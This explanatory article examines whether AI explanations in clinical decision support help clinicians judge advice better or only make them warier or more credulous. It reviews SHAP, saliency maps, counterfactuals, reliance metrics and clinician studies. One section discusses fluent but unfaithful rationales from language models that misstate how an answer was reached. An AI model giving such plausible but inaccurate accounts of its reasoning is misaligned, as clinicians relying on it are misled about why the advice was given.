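# Do AI explanations make clinicians more critical and better at judging the advice?

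## What explanations do medical AI systems give, and what are they for?

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician a prediction, diagnosis or recommendation about a particular patient. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces such systems back to the late 1950s and reports that they at first worked by fixed rules. Most current systems use machine learning, in which developers fit a statistical model to the records of many past patients. These models can combine dozens of measurements, and often neither the clinician nor the developer can follow how they reach a given output. Many systems therefore show an explanation with the advice, meaning anything meant to tell the user why the system gave it.

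AI systems explain their advice partly in the hope that clinicians will examine it more critically. Explanations might also help clinicians tell good advice from bad, which is different from being more critical, since a clinician who doubts everything will catch the errors but reject sound advice too.

### One alert, six displays

In a hypothetical case, a 67-year-old woman arrives in an emergency department with a fever. She is breathing 26 times a minute, and her blood lactate, which often rises when tissues run short of oxygen, is 3.8 mmol/L (normal is below about 2). A doctor orders a blood culture, and the hospital's software estimates her risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at 0.72. Doctors often have to choose a treatment for sepsis before any test confirms it. The software's designers decide what the doctor sees beside the risk estimate.

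| Kind of display | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Prediction with confidence only | "Sepsis risk 0.72 (high)" |
| Feature attribution | A bar chart starting from an average risk of 0.30: lactate +0.20, respiratory rate +0.14, procalcitonin (a blood marker of infection) +0.11, platelet count −0.03 |
| Saliency map | The patient's chest X-ray with a red patch over the lower right lung |
| Similar past cases | Five earlier patients with close measurements, four of whom had sepsis |
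| Counterfactual | "The risk would be 0.28 (low) if lactate were 1.2 instead of 3.8" |
| Written rationale | "Fever, fast breathing and a raised lactate together suggest a serious infection that is affecting the circulation." |

Real products are similar. The FDA (2024), the US regulator of medical devices, has authorised a sepsis test called the Sepsis ImmunoScore. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026), written by the test's makers and their collaborators, describes a model that converts up to 22 measurements into a risk probability and one of four risk categories. The results screen also shows which data influenced the result most.

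The number in the top row is informative, but it doesn't explain the prediction. If the model is well calibrated, about 72 of every 100 patients with this score will turn out to have sepsis.

**Feature attribution** divides the model's output among the patient's measurements, or "features". *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the most common method, which uses a calculation from game theory. SHAP starts from a base value, the prediction the model would make if it had no data on this patient. It then adds the measurements one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected prediction. The base value and these changes must add up to the output, for example 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.14 + 0.11 − 0.03 = 0.72.

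The order in which measurements are added matters when they interact. Suppose that in this model a high lactate counts for more in a patient who is also breathing fast, and that the other measurements act separately. Lactate raises the predicted risk by 0.10 if it is added before the respiratory rate and by 0.30 if it is added after. SHAP averages over all possible orders, which gives the 0.20 on the chart. With 22 measurements there are more than 10²¹ orders, so software approximates the average. It commonly does this by treating the measurements as independent, although they seldom are in a sick patient.

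*Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* gives an example of the same form. A model predicted a 0.84 risk of death for an intensive care patient, and SHAP attributed 0.31 of that risk to the ratio of two blood proteins.

Most hospital research uses displays of this kind. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed sixteen studies of what hospital staff think of AI advice that comes with explanations. All sixteen used SHAP, another measure of feature importance, or LIME, a related method that fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single patient. Only two also showed similar patients or example cases, and only one showed counterfactuals.

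**Saliency maps** need an image, so suppose a second model reads the woman's chest X-ray and reports pneumonia. A common method, Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), works on convolutional neural networks, which analyse pictures through stacked layers of pattern detectors. The software calculates how strongly the pneumonia score depends on each detector in the last of these layers. It weights each detector's activity map by that amount, adds the maps and drops the negative values, leaving only the regions that raise the pneumonia score. The result is coarse (14 by 14 cells in some standard networks), and the software stretches it over the X-ray as a patch of colour.

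A highlighted patch on an image shows where the model picked something up, but not what it was. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, give the example of a highlighted kidney. A doctor recognises the kidney but cannot know whether the model responded to it or to something spurious in the same spot. They think the problem is smaller for health records, where a single item such as a glucose level already means something to a clinician.

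The software finds **similar past cases** by measuring how much the woman's record differs from each stored record, then displays the closest matches with their outcomes. Someone has to choose how to measure similarity, and a measure that gives more weight to age than to lactate will bring up different cases from one that favours lactate.

**Counterfactuals** state what would have to be different about a patient for the model's output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that an ideal counterfactual changes the input values as little as possible. The software looks for such a change by trying altered versions of the patient's data. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes the counterfactual as another patient, possibly fictitious, who closely resembles the real one but gets the opposite prediction. The method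 also works for reassuring outputs. *Temporal Sepsis Modeling* (2026) applies it to patients whom a model places just on the safe side of its decision threshold, to find out what would move them across it.

The counterfactual and the bar chart can differ on how much lactate matters. In the invented case, a normal lactate would lower the risk by 0.44, more than twice the 0.20 on the chart, because the chart compares the patient with an average and divides the effect of the interaction between lactate and breathing across both measurements. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and a doctor who has seen only one may not realise this. The counterfactual is also not a treatment plan, because the method Wachter and her co-authors proposed does not require knowledge of causes, and lowering a lactate value does not cure an infection. The change it describes may also be unrealistic,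 in which case, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cautions, the explanation may be of little clinical use.

**Written rationales** now usually come from a large language model, a program that generates text piece by piece. Sometimes the same model also produces the diagnosis. In other designs, it receives another model's output and the patient's chart, then writes a rationale for that output.

### Built in or added afterwards

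Most of these displays are added to an existing model. The alternative is a model simple enough to need no added explanation. As Lundberg and Lee write, "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Suppose the hospital scrapped its software, gave patients two points for a lactate above 2, one for fast breathing and one for fever, and treated those with three or more points. The doctor could add up the points in her head and see which findings brought the patient to the treatment threshold. Researchers call such a model interpretable by design. The usual examples are short decision trees and linear formulas.

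A complex model can't serve as its own explanation, so Lundberg and Lee treat the explanation as a second, simpler model that approximates the original. Unlike the points score, where only the score can be wrong, a system with an added explanation can get the prediction, the explanation, or both wrong, and nothing on the screen shows which.

Simple models are often less accurate than complex ones, but not always. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate machine learning methods and was as readable as an ordinary clinical score. They defend adding explanations to complex models, but still advise using a simple model wherever one will do.

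### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the system reached its output, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. The two are easy to confuse because a doctor at the bedside can judge only plausibility.

Suppose the sepsis model relied heavily on the time of the blood draw, because night-time samples in its training records came mostly from patients who already looked ill. The written rationale about fever, breathing and lactate would still sound medically reasonable, so it would be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful bar chart would put "time of blood draw" at the top. That would look absurd, but the doctor would learn from it that the 0.72 depended heavily on when staff drew the blood.

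Among the usual methods, SHAP offers some guarantees of faithfulness. Its contributions sum to the model's output, but so would countless other ways of dividing up 0.72. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one division also meets two conditions: a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. The proof assumes a particular way of representing a missing measurement, and choosing a different one produces different contributions. Cinà and colleagues add that different techniques can give inconsistent explanations, and that there is no obvious ground truth for deciding which is right.

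A written rationale is less closely tied to the model than this, because no arithmetic links its sentences to the number. According to research on faithfulness summarised in *Beyond Accuracy*, a fluent explanation may not match the computation behind the answer. This seems the most worrying combination of the six, since fluency also makes a reason sound good.

### Winning trust and catching errors

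Physicians wanted computers to explain their advice long before machine learning. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate fifteen requirements for a computer consultant on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions came first, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth, at −0.45. The sample was not neutral, since 85 of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing and the rest had ties to Stanford.

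The programs of that time, known as expert systems, could meet the request literally. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised on infections and antibiotics, ran on if-then rules, and its explanations restated those rules in English. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes why this disappointed people. One MYCIN rule was that an infection in a patient living in California's San Joaquin Valley may be fungal. Displaying the rule was a faithful explanation of the program's reasoning, but it left out why living there should matter, which a doctor would want to know.

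Teach and Shortliffe concluded that a system should justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", and expected physicians to reject one that did not. One hope, still common, is that explanations will lead clinicians to trust the system and use it. Gambetti and colleagues, for example, present explainable AI as a response to clinicians who hesitate to rely on models whose workings they cannot see.

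The other hope is that clinicians will notice when the system is wrong. Cinà and colleagues describe how this might go. An explanation reveals that the model treated certain lab results as harmless, the clinician finds those same results worrying, and she sets the prediction aside. (Other researchers dispute that explanations of single predictions belong in clinical use at all.)

Selvaraju and colleagues matched the purpose of explanations to how well a system performs compared with people. When the system is much weaker, explanations should expose its failures; when it is about as good, they should establish "appropriate trust". This division suits a developer deciding what to fix next. It is less useful to a doctor, who needs explanations to serve both purposes at once, because a system that performs well on average can still be wrong about an individual patient.

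The two hopes correspond to two kinds of mistake. *Over-reliance* is following advice that is wrong. The FDA listed it among the risks to health when it authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, and required the labelling to include a statement that nobody should use the output alone to decide whether a patient has sepsis. *Under-reliance* is rejecting advice that is right. Watson and colleagues note that clinicians who get too many false alarms from automatic sepsis alerts may come to dismiss all the warnings, including correct ones.

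*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. It is only one cause of over-reliance. A doctor may also follow a wrong alert because the case is hard and she would have made the same mistake alone.

An explanation that makes doctors more willing to accept any advice will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, and one that makes them warier of all advice will do the opposite. An explanation can reduce both only if it makes doctors more likely to accept correct advice and less likely to accept incorrect advice. Detecting this effect requires formal measures of reliance as well as a count of how often doctors agree with the system.

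Suppose the alert is wrong: the woman has no infection, and an unwitnessed seizure at home explains her lactate, breathing and temperature. The bar chart puts lactate at the top, which may accurately show what led the model to raise the alert. One doctor sees a familiar sign of sepsis and orders antibiotics. Another wonders what else could have raised the lactate and asks the family what happened that morning.

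## How can better judgement be told apart from mere distrust?

The doctor who catches the software's error by asking the family what happened that morning may be a better judge of its advice than her colleague, or she may question every alert in the same way. One wrong alert is not enough to tell which is true.

Advice can be right or wrong, and a doctor can follow or reject it, which gives four possible outcomes.

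| | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance (error caught) |

Clinicians who become more wary reject more of the AI's advice whether it is right or wrong, while those whose judgement improves reject more of only the wrong advice. Both changes raise the total number of rejections, so researchers have to count rejections of right and wrong advice separately to tell them apart.

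### A worked example

In this invented example, the sepsis software gives a yes-or-no verdict on 200 patients and is right about 160 of them. A group of doctors sees the verdicts without explanations. The table compares their decisions with three possible results of adding an explanation.

| | Right advice followed (of 160) | Wrong advice rejected (of 40) | Good decisions (of 200) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
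| Baseline, no explanation | 128 | 20 | 148 | 0.84 |
| Doctors become more credulous | 144 | 12 | 156 | 0.76 |
| Doctors become more sceptical | 112 | 25 | 137 | 0.84 |
| Doctors become better judges | 136 | 26 | 162 | 1.42 |

Compared with baseline, the sceptical doctors catch five more errors but also reject sixteen more pieces of correct advice. The better judges catch six more errors and accept eight more pieces of correct advice. They are not more critical overall, because they reject 50 pieces of advice, compared with 52 at baseline and 73 for the sceptics.

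The last column comes from signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise. Each piece of advice strikes a doctor as more or less convincing. Right advice is more convincing on average, but some wrong advice is convincing too. The doctor follows whatever lies above her *acceptance threshold*, meaning how convincing advice must seem before she acts on it. If she raises the threshold, she rejects more advice of both kinds. Her *discrimination* is her ability to tell right advice from wrong, wherever she sets the threshold, and d′ ("d-prime") measures it:

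d′ = z(rate of following right advice) − z(rate of following wrong advice)

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for a rate of 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about −0.84 for 20%. At baseline the doctors follow 80% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, so d′ is 0.84 − 0 = 0.84. The sceptics follow 70% and 37.5%, which gives 0.52 + 0.32 = 0.84 again. They have moved their threshold and are no better at spotting errors. A doctor who follows right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero. (The formula assumes that impressions of right and wrong advice vary by the same amount around their averages.)

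A hospital may sometimes want a higher threshold. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold, which depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. On this view, clinicians over-rely on the AI when their threshold is too low for the stakes, and are reflexively suspicious when it is too high. In the example, the sceptics' approach would reduce overall harm only if following a wrong verdict did, on average, more than 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (16 ÷ 5). With sepsis the ratio isn't obvious, because a doctor can leave a patient untreated either by following a wrong all-clear or by rejecting a right alarm. In any case, a hospital that only wants doctors to be warier could ask them to be, without providing explanations.

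### Why accuracy can rise while doctors catch fewer errors

The credulous doctors make 8 more good decisions than at baseline, even though they catch 12 errors instead of 20. The software is right four times in five, so by agreeing with it more often they accept 16 more correct verdicts and 8 more wrong ones. A doctor who followed every verdict would catch no errors but still make 160 good decisions, and only the better judges make more.

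*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in yes-or-no decisions, people can become more accurate by following more of an AI's advice, without getting better at judging it. If the AI is right with probability p and users cannot tell its right advice from its wrong advice, their expected accuracy is (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × A, where A is the share of advice they follow. When p is above 50%, accuracy rises steadily with A. For example, when p is 80%, following ten percentage points more of the advice adds six percentage points of accuracy.

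*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that resembles the credulous row. In the experiment, 240 lay people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, with a written rationale for each. Accuracy was 61.8% with the bare verdict and 66.9% with the fullest display. The group with the fullest display followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). d′ was about 0.38 with the fullest display and 0.31 with the bare verdict, so the two groups differed mostly in their threshold for accepting advice. The lower rejection rate may be due to chance, since a test across all four groups in the study found no clear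 difference on wrong advice, but there was no sign that the extra information helped anyone spot errors.

The share of advice that people follow is no better a measure of judgement. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a user who follows two-thirds of the advice from an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. If she rejects exactly the wrong third, she is right every time. If she follows all the wrong advice and rejects half of the right advice, she is right only a third of the time.

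### Comparing decisions before and after advice

Even d′ can be misleading if researchers calculate it from final decisions alone. Suppose a doctor never looks at the software's advice and diagnoses 70% of patients correctly, whether or not the software is right about them. On a yes-or-no question, her answer will match right advice 70% of the time and wrong advice 30% of the time. Her d′ is then about 1.05, higher than that of the baseline doctors in the example, but it reflects her skill at diagnosis rather than at judging advice.

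Many researchers therefore ask for an answer before showing the advice, then let the person revise it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures based on this design:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which the person switches to the advice.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person keeps the first answer.

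Both measures exclude cases where a person's first answer already agrees with the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that these cases cannot show reliance, because the person may have stuck to her own view.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. When the software highlighted the words that had influenced it, the figures were 38.9% and 69.5%. Only the increase in relative AI reliance was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the highlighting reduced under-reliance without making people follow advice indiscriminately.

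They also read the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. That seems too generous, because the same participants kept their first answer in 70.4% of the cases where the advice was right and they were wrong. Participants were reluctant to change their answers, but they barely distinguished right advice from wrong. Either measure can mislead in this way if read without the other.

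Larger samples that include clinicians show the same kind of stubbornness. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets, four of them from dermatology and colonoscopy. When people disagreed with the AI, they rejected its wrong advice 80% of the time but adopted its right advice only 34% of the time. These averages give a d′ of about 0.43, which indicates some ability to tell right advice from wrong, but much of the 80% comes from a general reluctance to change one's mind.

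Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured it. Ten judged it from final decisions, ten used the before-and-after measures, and two used a scheme that also classifies cases where the first answer and the advice agree.

When the answer is a number, such as a dose or a risk, a doctor can move part of the way towards the advice. The usual measure is then the *weight of advice*:

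weight of advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| ÷ |advice − initial estimate|

If a doctor first puts the feverish woman's risk of sepsis at 0.40, sees the software's estimate of 0.72 and settles on 0.56, the doctor has moved 0.16 of the 0.32 between her first estimate and the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. Because it uses absolute distances, it also gives 0.5 for a doctor who moves away from the advice, to 0.24, so researchers need to check the direction of the change.

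Weight of advice measures how much advice influences doctors. An explanation that raises the average weight from 0.3 to 0.5 has made the software more persuasive, but it has improved doctors' judgement only if the weight rises for accurate advice and stays low, or falls, for inaccurate advice.

### What confidence and trust can show

Doctors also have to know when to doubt their own conclusions. *Confidence calibration* is how closely a person's confidence matches how often she is right. To measure it, researchers ask doctors to rate their confidence in each decision, group the decisions by rating, and compare each group's rating with its share of correct answers. A well-calibrated doctor who says she is 80% sure is right in about 80 of 100 such cases.

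An explanation can improve decisions and worsen calibration at the same time. The credulous doctors in the example are right 78% of the time, up from 74%. If their average confidence rose from 74% to 90%, they would be overconfident by 12 percentage points and less likely to seek a second opinion. Even well-calibrated confidence may fail to discriminate between right and wrong decisions. A doctor who reported 74% confidence in every baseline decision would be perfectly calibrated on average, but her ratings would be no help in choosing which decisions to check.

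Many studies ask about trust instead, usually with agree-or-disagree statements such as "I think I can trust the AI." *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025), which covers 82 studies, reports that most papers on evaluating explanations concentrate on understanding, trust and performance. But trust is an attitude to the system as a whole, while reliance is what someone does with a particular piece of advice. A doctor may follow an alert she distrusts because she has no time to check it, or reject one from software she trusts because it contradicts what she sees at the bedside.

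Even people's answers to direct questions about reliance predict their behaviour only moderately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed it, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. A perfect correlation would still not show whether people judged the advice well, because following advice includes following wrong advice. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), higher ratings of people's relationship with the AI, including their trust in it, correlated with both higher accuracy (0.26) and more over-reliance (0.22). Behaviour can also change when trust barely does. In the hotel review experiment, people who saw explanations adopted right advice more often, but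 their average trust was 4.40 out of 7, compared with 4.45 without explanations.

### What a sound test needs

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to give comparable doctors the same advice about the same patients, with and without the explanation. If they compare explained advice with no advice, they will credit the explanation with whatever the advice did.

The test must also include wrong advice. Without any, as in a study of myocardial infarction (heart attack), over-reliance cannot occur, and a doctor who agrees with everything gets a perfect score. A few wrong cases still give only a coarse measure. Participants in the used-car experiment judged 16 cars each, with wrong advice on about four, so one person's rejection rate could change only in steps of about 25 percentage points. Someone who rejects all four has a rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. Statisticians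 avoid this by adding half a case to each count, but the better remedy is to include more wrong advice or more people. In a small test, a user can also beat the AI by chance. Schoeffer and colleagues calculated that if an AI is right in seven of ten cases and a user follows seven of its recommendations at random, the user beats the AI about 18% of the time.

A third requirement is a baseline without AI, because doctors would get some hard cases wrong anyway. If 50% of doctors follow a wrong verdict from the AI and 45% of unaided doctors make the same mistake, the AI has misled far fewer than half of them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends also comparing the human-AI team with the AI alone, and with the best result possible from combining the information in the human's and the AI's answers, which shows how much room for improvement there was.

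An unaided first answer from each doctor shows most clearly what the advice changed, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected one. But people may cling to an answer they have already given, and many real systems show their advice before the doctor has formed a view. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an image-labelling experiment in which asking for a first answer reduced both the share of advice people followed and their accuracy. Where asking for a first answer would distort the task too much, researchers can use a separate unaided group as the baseline, although this cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

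Finally, researchers have to report results for right and wrong advice separately, and few do. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of healthcare professionals using AI advice. Thirteen separated their results. Thirty-three measured performance, mostly as overall accuracy, which cannot show whether clinicians judged the advice better or just followed it more often.

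### The cost in realism

Useful AI systems are rarely wrong, so researchers usually include extra errors in their tests. Schemmer and colleagues had software that was 86% accurate, but to get enough wrong advice to study, they chose reviews on which it was right exactly half the time. Overall accuracy in such a test is a poor guide to accuracy in practice. In the used-car experiment, people who saw the fullest display did 9.6 percentage points better than those who saw only the verdict when the advice was right, and 8.4 points worse when it was wrong. The AI was right 75% of the time, so the overall gain was 5.1 points. If it had been right half the time, the same behaviour would have produced a gain of only 0.6 points.

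Doctors may also behave differently depending on how often the advice is wrong. People who notice frequent errors have good reason to raise their threshold for accepting advice, and a doctor who has seen fifty correct alerts in a row may stop checking. In principle, d′ carries over better from the test to the ward, because it doesn't depend directly on how many errors the test contains. But it does depend on which errors researchers choose, and if they choose glaring ones, doctors will look more discerning than they would be on the ward.

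Studies that use written cases may also miss the checks that an explanation is supposed to prompt, because a doctor reading a case cannot return to the patient or question the family. Twelve of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review used written cases, and most of the others used images or video. These formats let researchers show every doctor the same information and settle the right answer in advance. Some experiments also simulate the AI, including seven of the 22 in Raees and Papangelis's review. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded 19 such studies because real models and explanation methods have limitations that a simulation can leave out.

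Testing on real patients avoids these problems but creates others. Researchers cannot ethically give doctors deliberately wrong advice about their care, and doctors may never learn whether a patient they treated immediately had sepsis. Errors are also rare. If the software were wrong about one patient in 20, doctors would have to assess about 800 patients to encounter the 40 errors in the example.

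## Do clinicians say explanations make them more critical, and does their behaviour agree?

Researchers have done many interviews with clinicians about AI explanations, since interviews take much less time than observing how clinicians respond to a system's mistakes. Clinicians mostly say that they want explanations and would use them to check the advice. Fewer studies also recorded what clinicians did when given an explanation, and their behaviour often didn't match what they said.

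### Critical of the advice, or of oneself

Some clinicians say these systems prompt them to think critically. Samhammer and colleagues (2022), in *Nothing works without the doctor*, interviewed 14 German physicians who had tried a system for kidney patients. It predicted the risk of infection and of losing a transplanted kidney over the next 90 days, and showed which data most influenced the prediction. Some physicians let the recommendation guide their thinking from the start, but a large proportion preferred to make their own assessment first and use the recommendation to question it.

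The recommendation itself prompted these physicians to question their own judgement, whatever reasons came with it. This may be a good habit, but a doctor who doubts herself whenever the software's advice differs from her own view can also abandon a correct diagnosis. The reasons mattered more when they were hard to follow, because physicians who could no longer make sense of a recommendation often went back to their own assessment. That would help them avoid errors only if wrong advice came with confusing reasons more often than right advice did.

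Van Dort and colleagues reviewed sixteen hospital studies, including this one, and found that staff in nine of them wanted explanations to validate the output. Dietitians who used a malnutrition score, for instance, looked at the factors behind it when they doubted the result. Staff also said that a system sometimes made them reconsider. But clinicians who "validate" may be testing the advice, or they may be using it to feel surer of a decision they have already made. Danish cardiologists said that a prediction tool had increased their confidence in the action they had chosen. Other clinicians used explanations to look for something they could treat, although most of the models were not designed for that.

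Staff more readily accepted predictions and explanations that fitted what they already knew. One intensive care clinician said that if an algorithm kept pointing to an unfamiliar biomarker, it would raise the question of whether the system was "spitting out utter nonsense" or clinicians had overlooked something. Comparing the reasons with existing knowledge should work well when the reasons are absurd, such as the time of a blood draw, but it works badly when wrong advice comes with familiar reasons or right advice with unfamiliar ones. In four of the studies, some staff could not make the comparison at all because they struggled to understand SHAP charts or values.

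Participants in several studies worried about over-reliance. The clinicians Van Dort and colleagues quote on this point worried about other people. One expected "a lot of people" to let the tool tell them what to do and stop assessing patients, and another thought novices might follow recommendations automatically. Interviews are a poor way to detect over-reliance in the interviewee, because a doctor who knew the advice was wrong would presumably not have followed it.

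In eleven of the sixteen studies the system was still a prototype or nearly finished, so many of the interviewees were describing what they expected to do. More recently, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in intensive care in Australia. None had used AI-driven decision support, so they too were describing what they expected. Seven of the 14 said explanations could relieve an overloaded clinician and prompt safety checks. Four said a plausible explanation could either reinforce or challenge the view they already held. Twelve said they would trust a system more if it agreed with their own understanding of the patient.

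The interviewers also showed participants a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient will set off the hospital's early warning score. For each of two patients, the screen listed the three main factors behind the alert according to each of two explanation methods. For the first patient, one method put the vital sign that had triggered the alarm at the top, and the other left it out. This did not trouble the participants much. They saw an alert as a reason to go and review the patient, and three said different explanations could lead to the same clinical decision.

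Rahman and colleagues conclude that clinicians tolerate such discrepancies as long as the prediction is accurate, and even use them to scrutinise the output. But every prediction in the exercise was correct, so ignoring a bad explanation had no downside for participants. The interviews don't show whether anyone would have taken a missing vital sign as a warning that the alert itself was wrong.

*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2024), which brings together many qualitative studies, reports that people see explanations as crucial particularly when the AI's result differs from the clinician's judgement. Some clinicians in those studies added that nobody asks doctors to explain their own diagnoses. Researchers have to observe clinicians at work to find out what they do with an explanation when they disagree with the AI.

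### Nine infants in Norway

For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues spent 18 months following the development of a system that predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Three hospital clinicians tried it on nine infants, and one of the researchers watched them work in the clinic for 73 hours.

The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need, but the clinicians couldn't say. So the developers showed them the prediction alone and waited for questions. The model put the first infant's risk at 1%, which matched the clinicians' own view, and they shrugged. The second infant also scored 1%, but the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs. One of them, called Hanne in the paper, asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video.

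The developers then added a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch. It shows clinicians which moments raised the score, much as a saliency map marks a region of an image, but not how the model works. The third infant scored 8%, with the risk rising near the end. Hanne and a colleague replayed the last 30 seconds and spotted a clenched fist. They explained that this can be a sign of cerebral palsy, but without other signs it is usually a coincidence.

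The clinicians thought the eighth infant's risk was low, but the system put it at 76%. Hanne first thought she had missed something. She watched the video again and did a standard assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant did not do well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the child more closely.

The clinicians actually went back to the video, which is better evidence that an explanation can prompt a check than an interview would be. How much the graph contributed is less clear. Hanne might have gone back because of the 76% score alone, and the graph may only have shown her where to look. Clinicians usually cannot diagnose cerebral palsy with confidence before a child is one or two years old, so nobody knew at the time whether the second look had made their assessment more accurate.

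The conditions also made it easier for the clinicians to be critical. They made their treatment decisions before seeing each prediction, so they had their own view to compare it with, and they had time to replay a video. A doctor responding to a sepsis alert may not have already formed a view or have time to review the evidence.

### Useful explanations that changed one decision

Radiologists in another study said that explanations helped them to challenge AI advice, and the researchers also recorded their decisions. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) asked ten experienced radiologists to stage lung cancers, which means judging from scans how far the disease has spread. For each patient, the radiologist chose a stage, then saw a recommended stage, and then saw an explanation, with a chance to revise the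 answer after each of the last two steps. Each radiologist read three cases, one with a heat map, one with a plot of broader concepts that the AI had supposedly learned, and one with a decision tree.

The researchers wrote the recommendations and explanations themselves from a consultant's reports, without using a real AI. For each radiologist, they altered one recommendation to create a disagreement.

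The radiologists said they were more likely to adopt a system with any of the three explanations than one with none, and they rated all three as useful for deciding whether to accept the recommendation. But they changed only one staging after seeing about 30 explanations between them.

The usefulness ratings are also less impressive than they appear. The researchers compared them with a score of 1, the bottom of the five-point scale, which meant that the explanation gave no useful information. No rating can fall below 1, so if a radiologist found an explanation even slightly useful, that rating counted in its favour. The median ratings were 3.5 for the heat map and 4 for each of the others. All ten participants are also co-authors of the paper.

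The explanations may still have been useful, even though only one revision followed them. A radiologist who has already rejected a wrong recommendation has nothing to revise, and the explanation may simply confirm that she was right. Radiologists' confidence did change after some explanations, mostly when they disagreed with the AI. Baskerville and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have had too little time to build trust, or that the recommended stage alone often revealed which tumours the AI had detected. Nearly all the changes of mind in this study happened before the radiologist had seen an explanation.

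### Two patients who should have stayed in hospital

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2022) tested clinicians' opinions and decisions using CORONET, a real tool that helps staff decide whether to admit cancer patients who have COVID-19. CORONET scores patients from 0 to 3 and recommends discharge for scores below 1. Its advice was wrong in two of the test cases.

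Twenty-three professionals, 18 of them doctors, decided what to do with ten invented patients. For the first five, they saw only the score and the recommendation. For the last five, they also saw a SHAP bar chart and a plot that placed the patient among the earlier patients used to build the model and showed those earlier patients' outcomes.

Beforehand, 20 of the 23 participants said they wanted to know which features had contributed to a recommendation. But the explanations made no significant difference to their satisfaction, their trust or their sense of understanding the model. One question was how well they understood when and why the model makes wrong recommendations, which is close to asking whether they had become better critics of it. Thirteen (57%) reported no change, 17% said they understood this less well than before, and only about a quarter said they understood it better.

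Participants seem to have welcomed the explanations more as support. In cases where they were unsure what to do, 52% found the tool more helpful with explanations, while 22% found it less helpful.

Each half of the test included one patient whom CORONET wrongly recommended sending home. Daniel had failing kidneys and tumour lysis syndrome, a dangerous condition in which dying cancer cells release their contents into the blood. Christine needed admission because of her recent chemotherapy. CORONET considers only how severe the COVID-19 is, so it missed both problems. Fifteen participants (65%) followed its advice on Daniel, which came without an explanation, and 11 (48%) followed its advice on Christine, which came with one. When the tool was right, nearly nine in ten made the correct decision.

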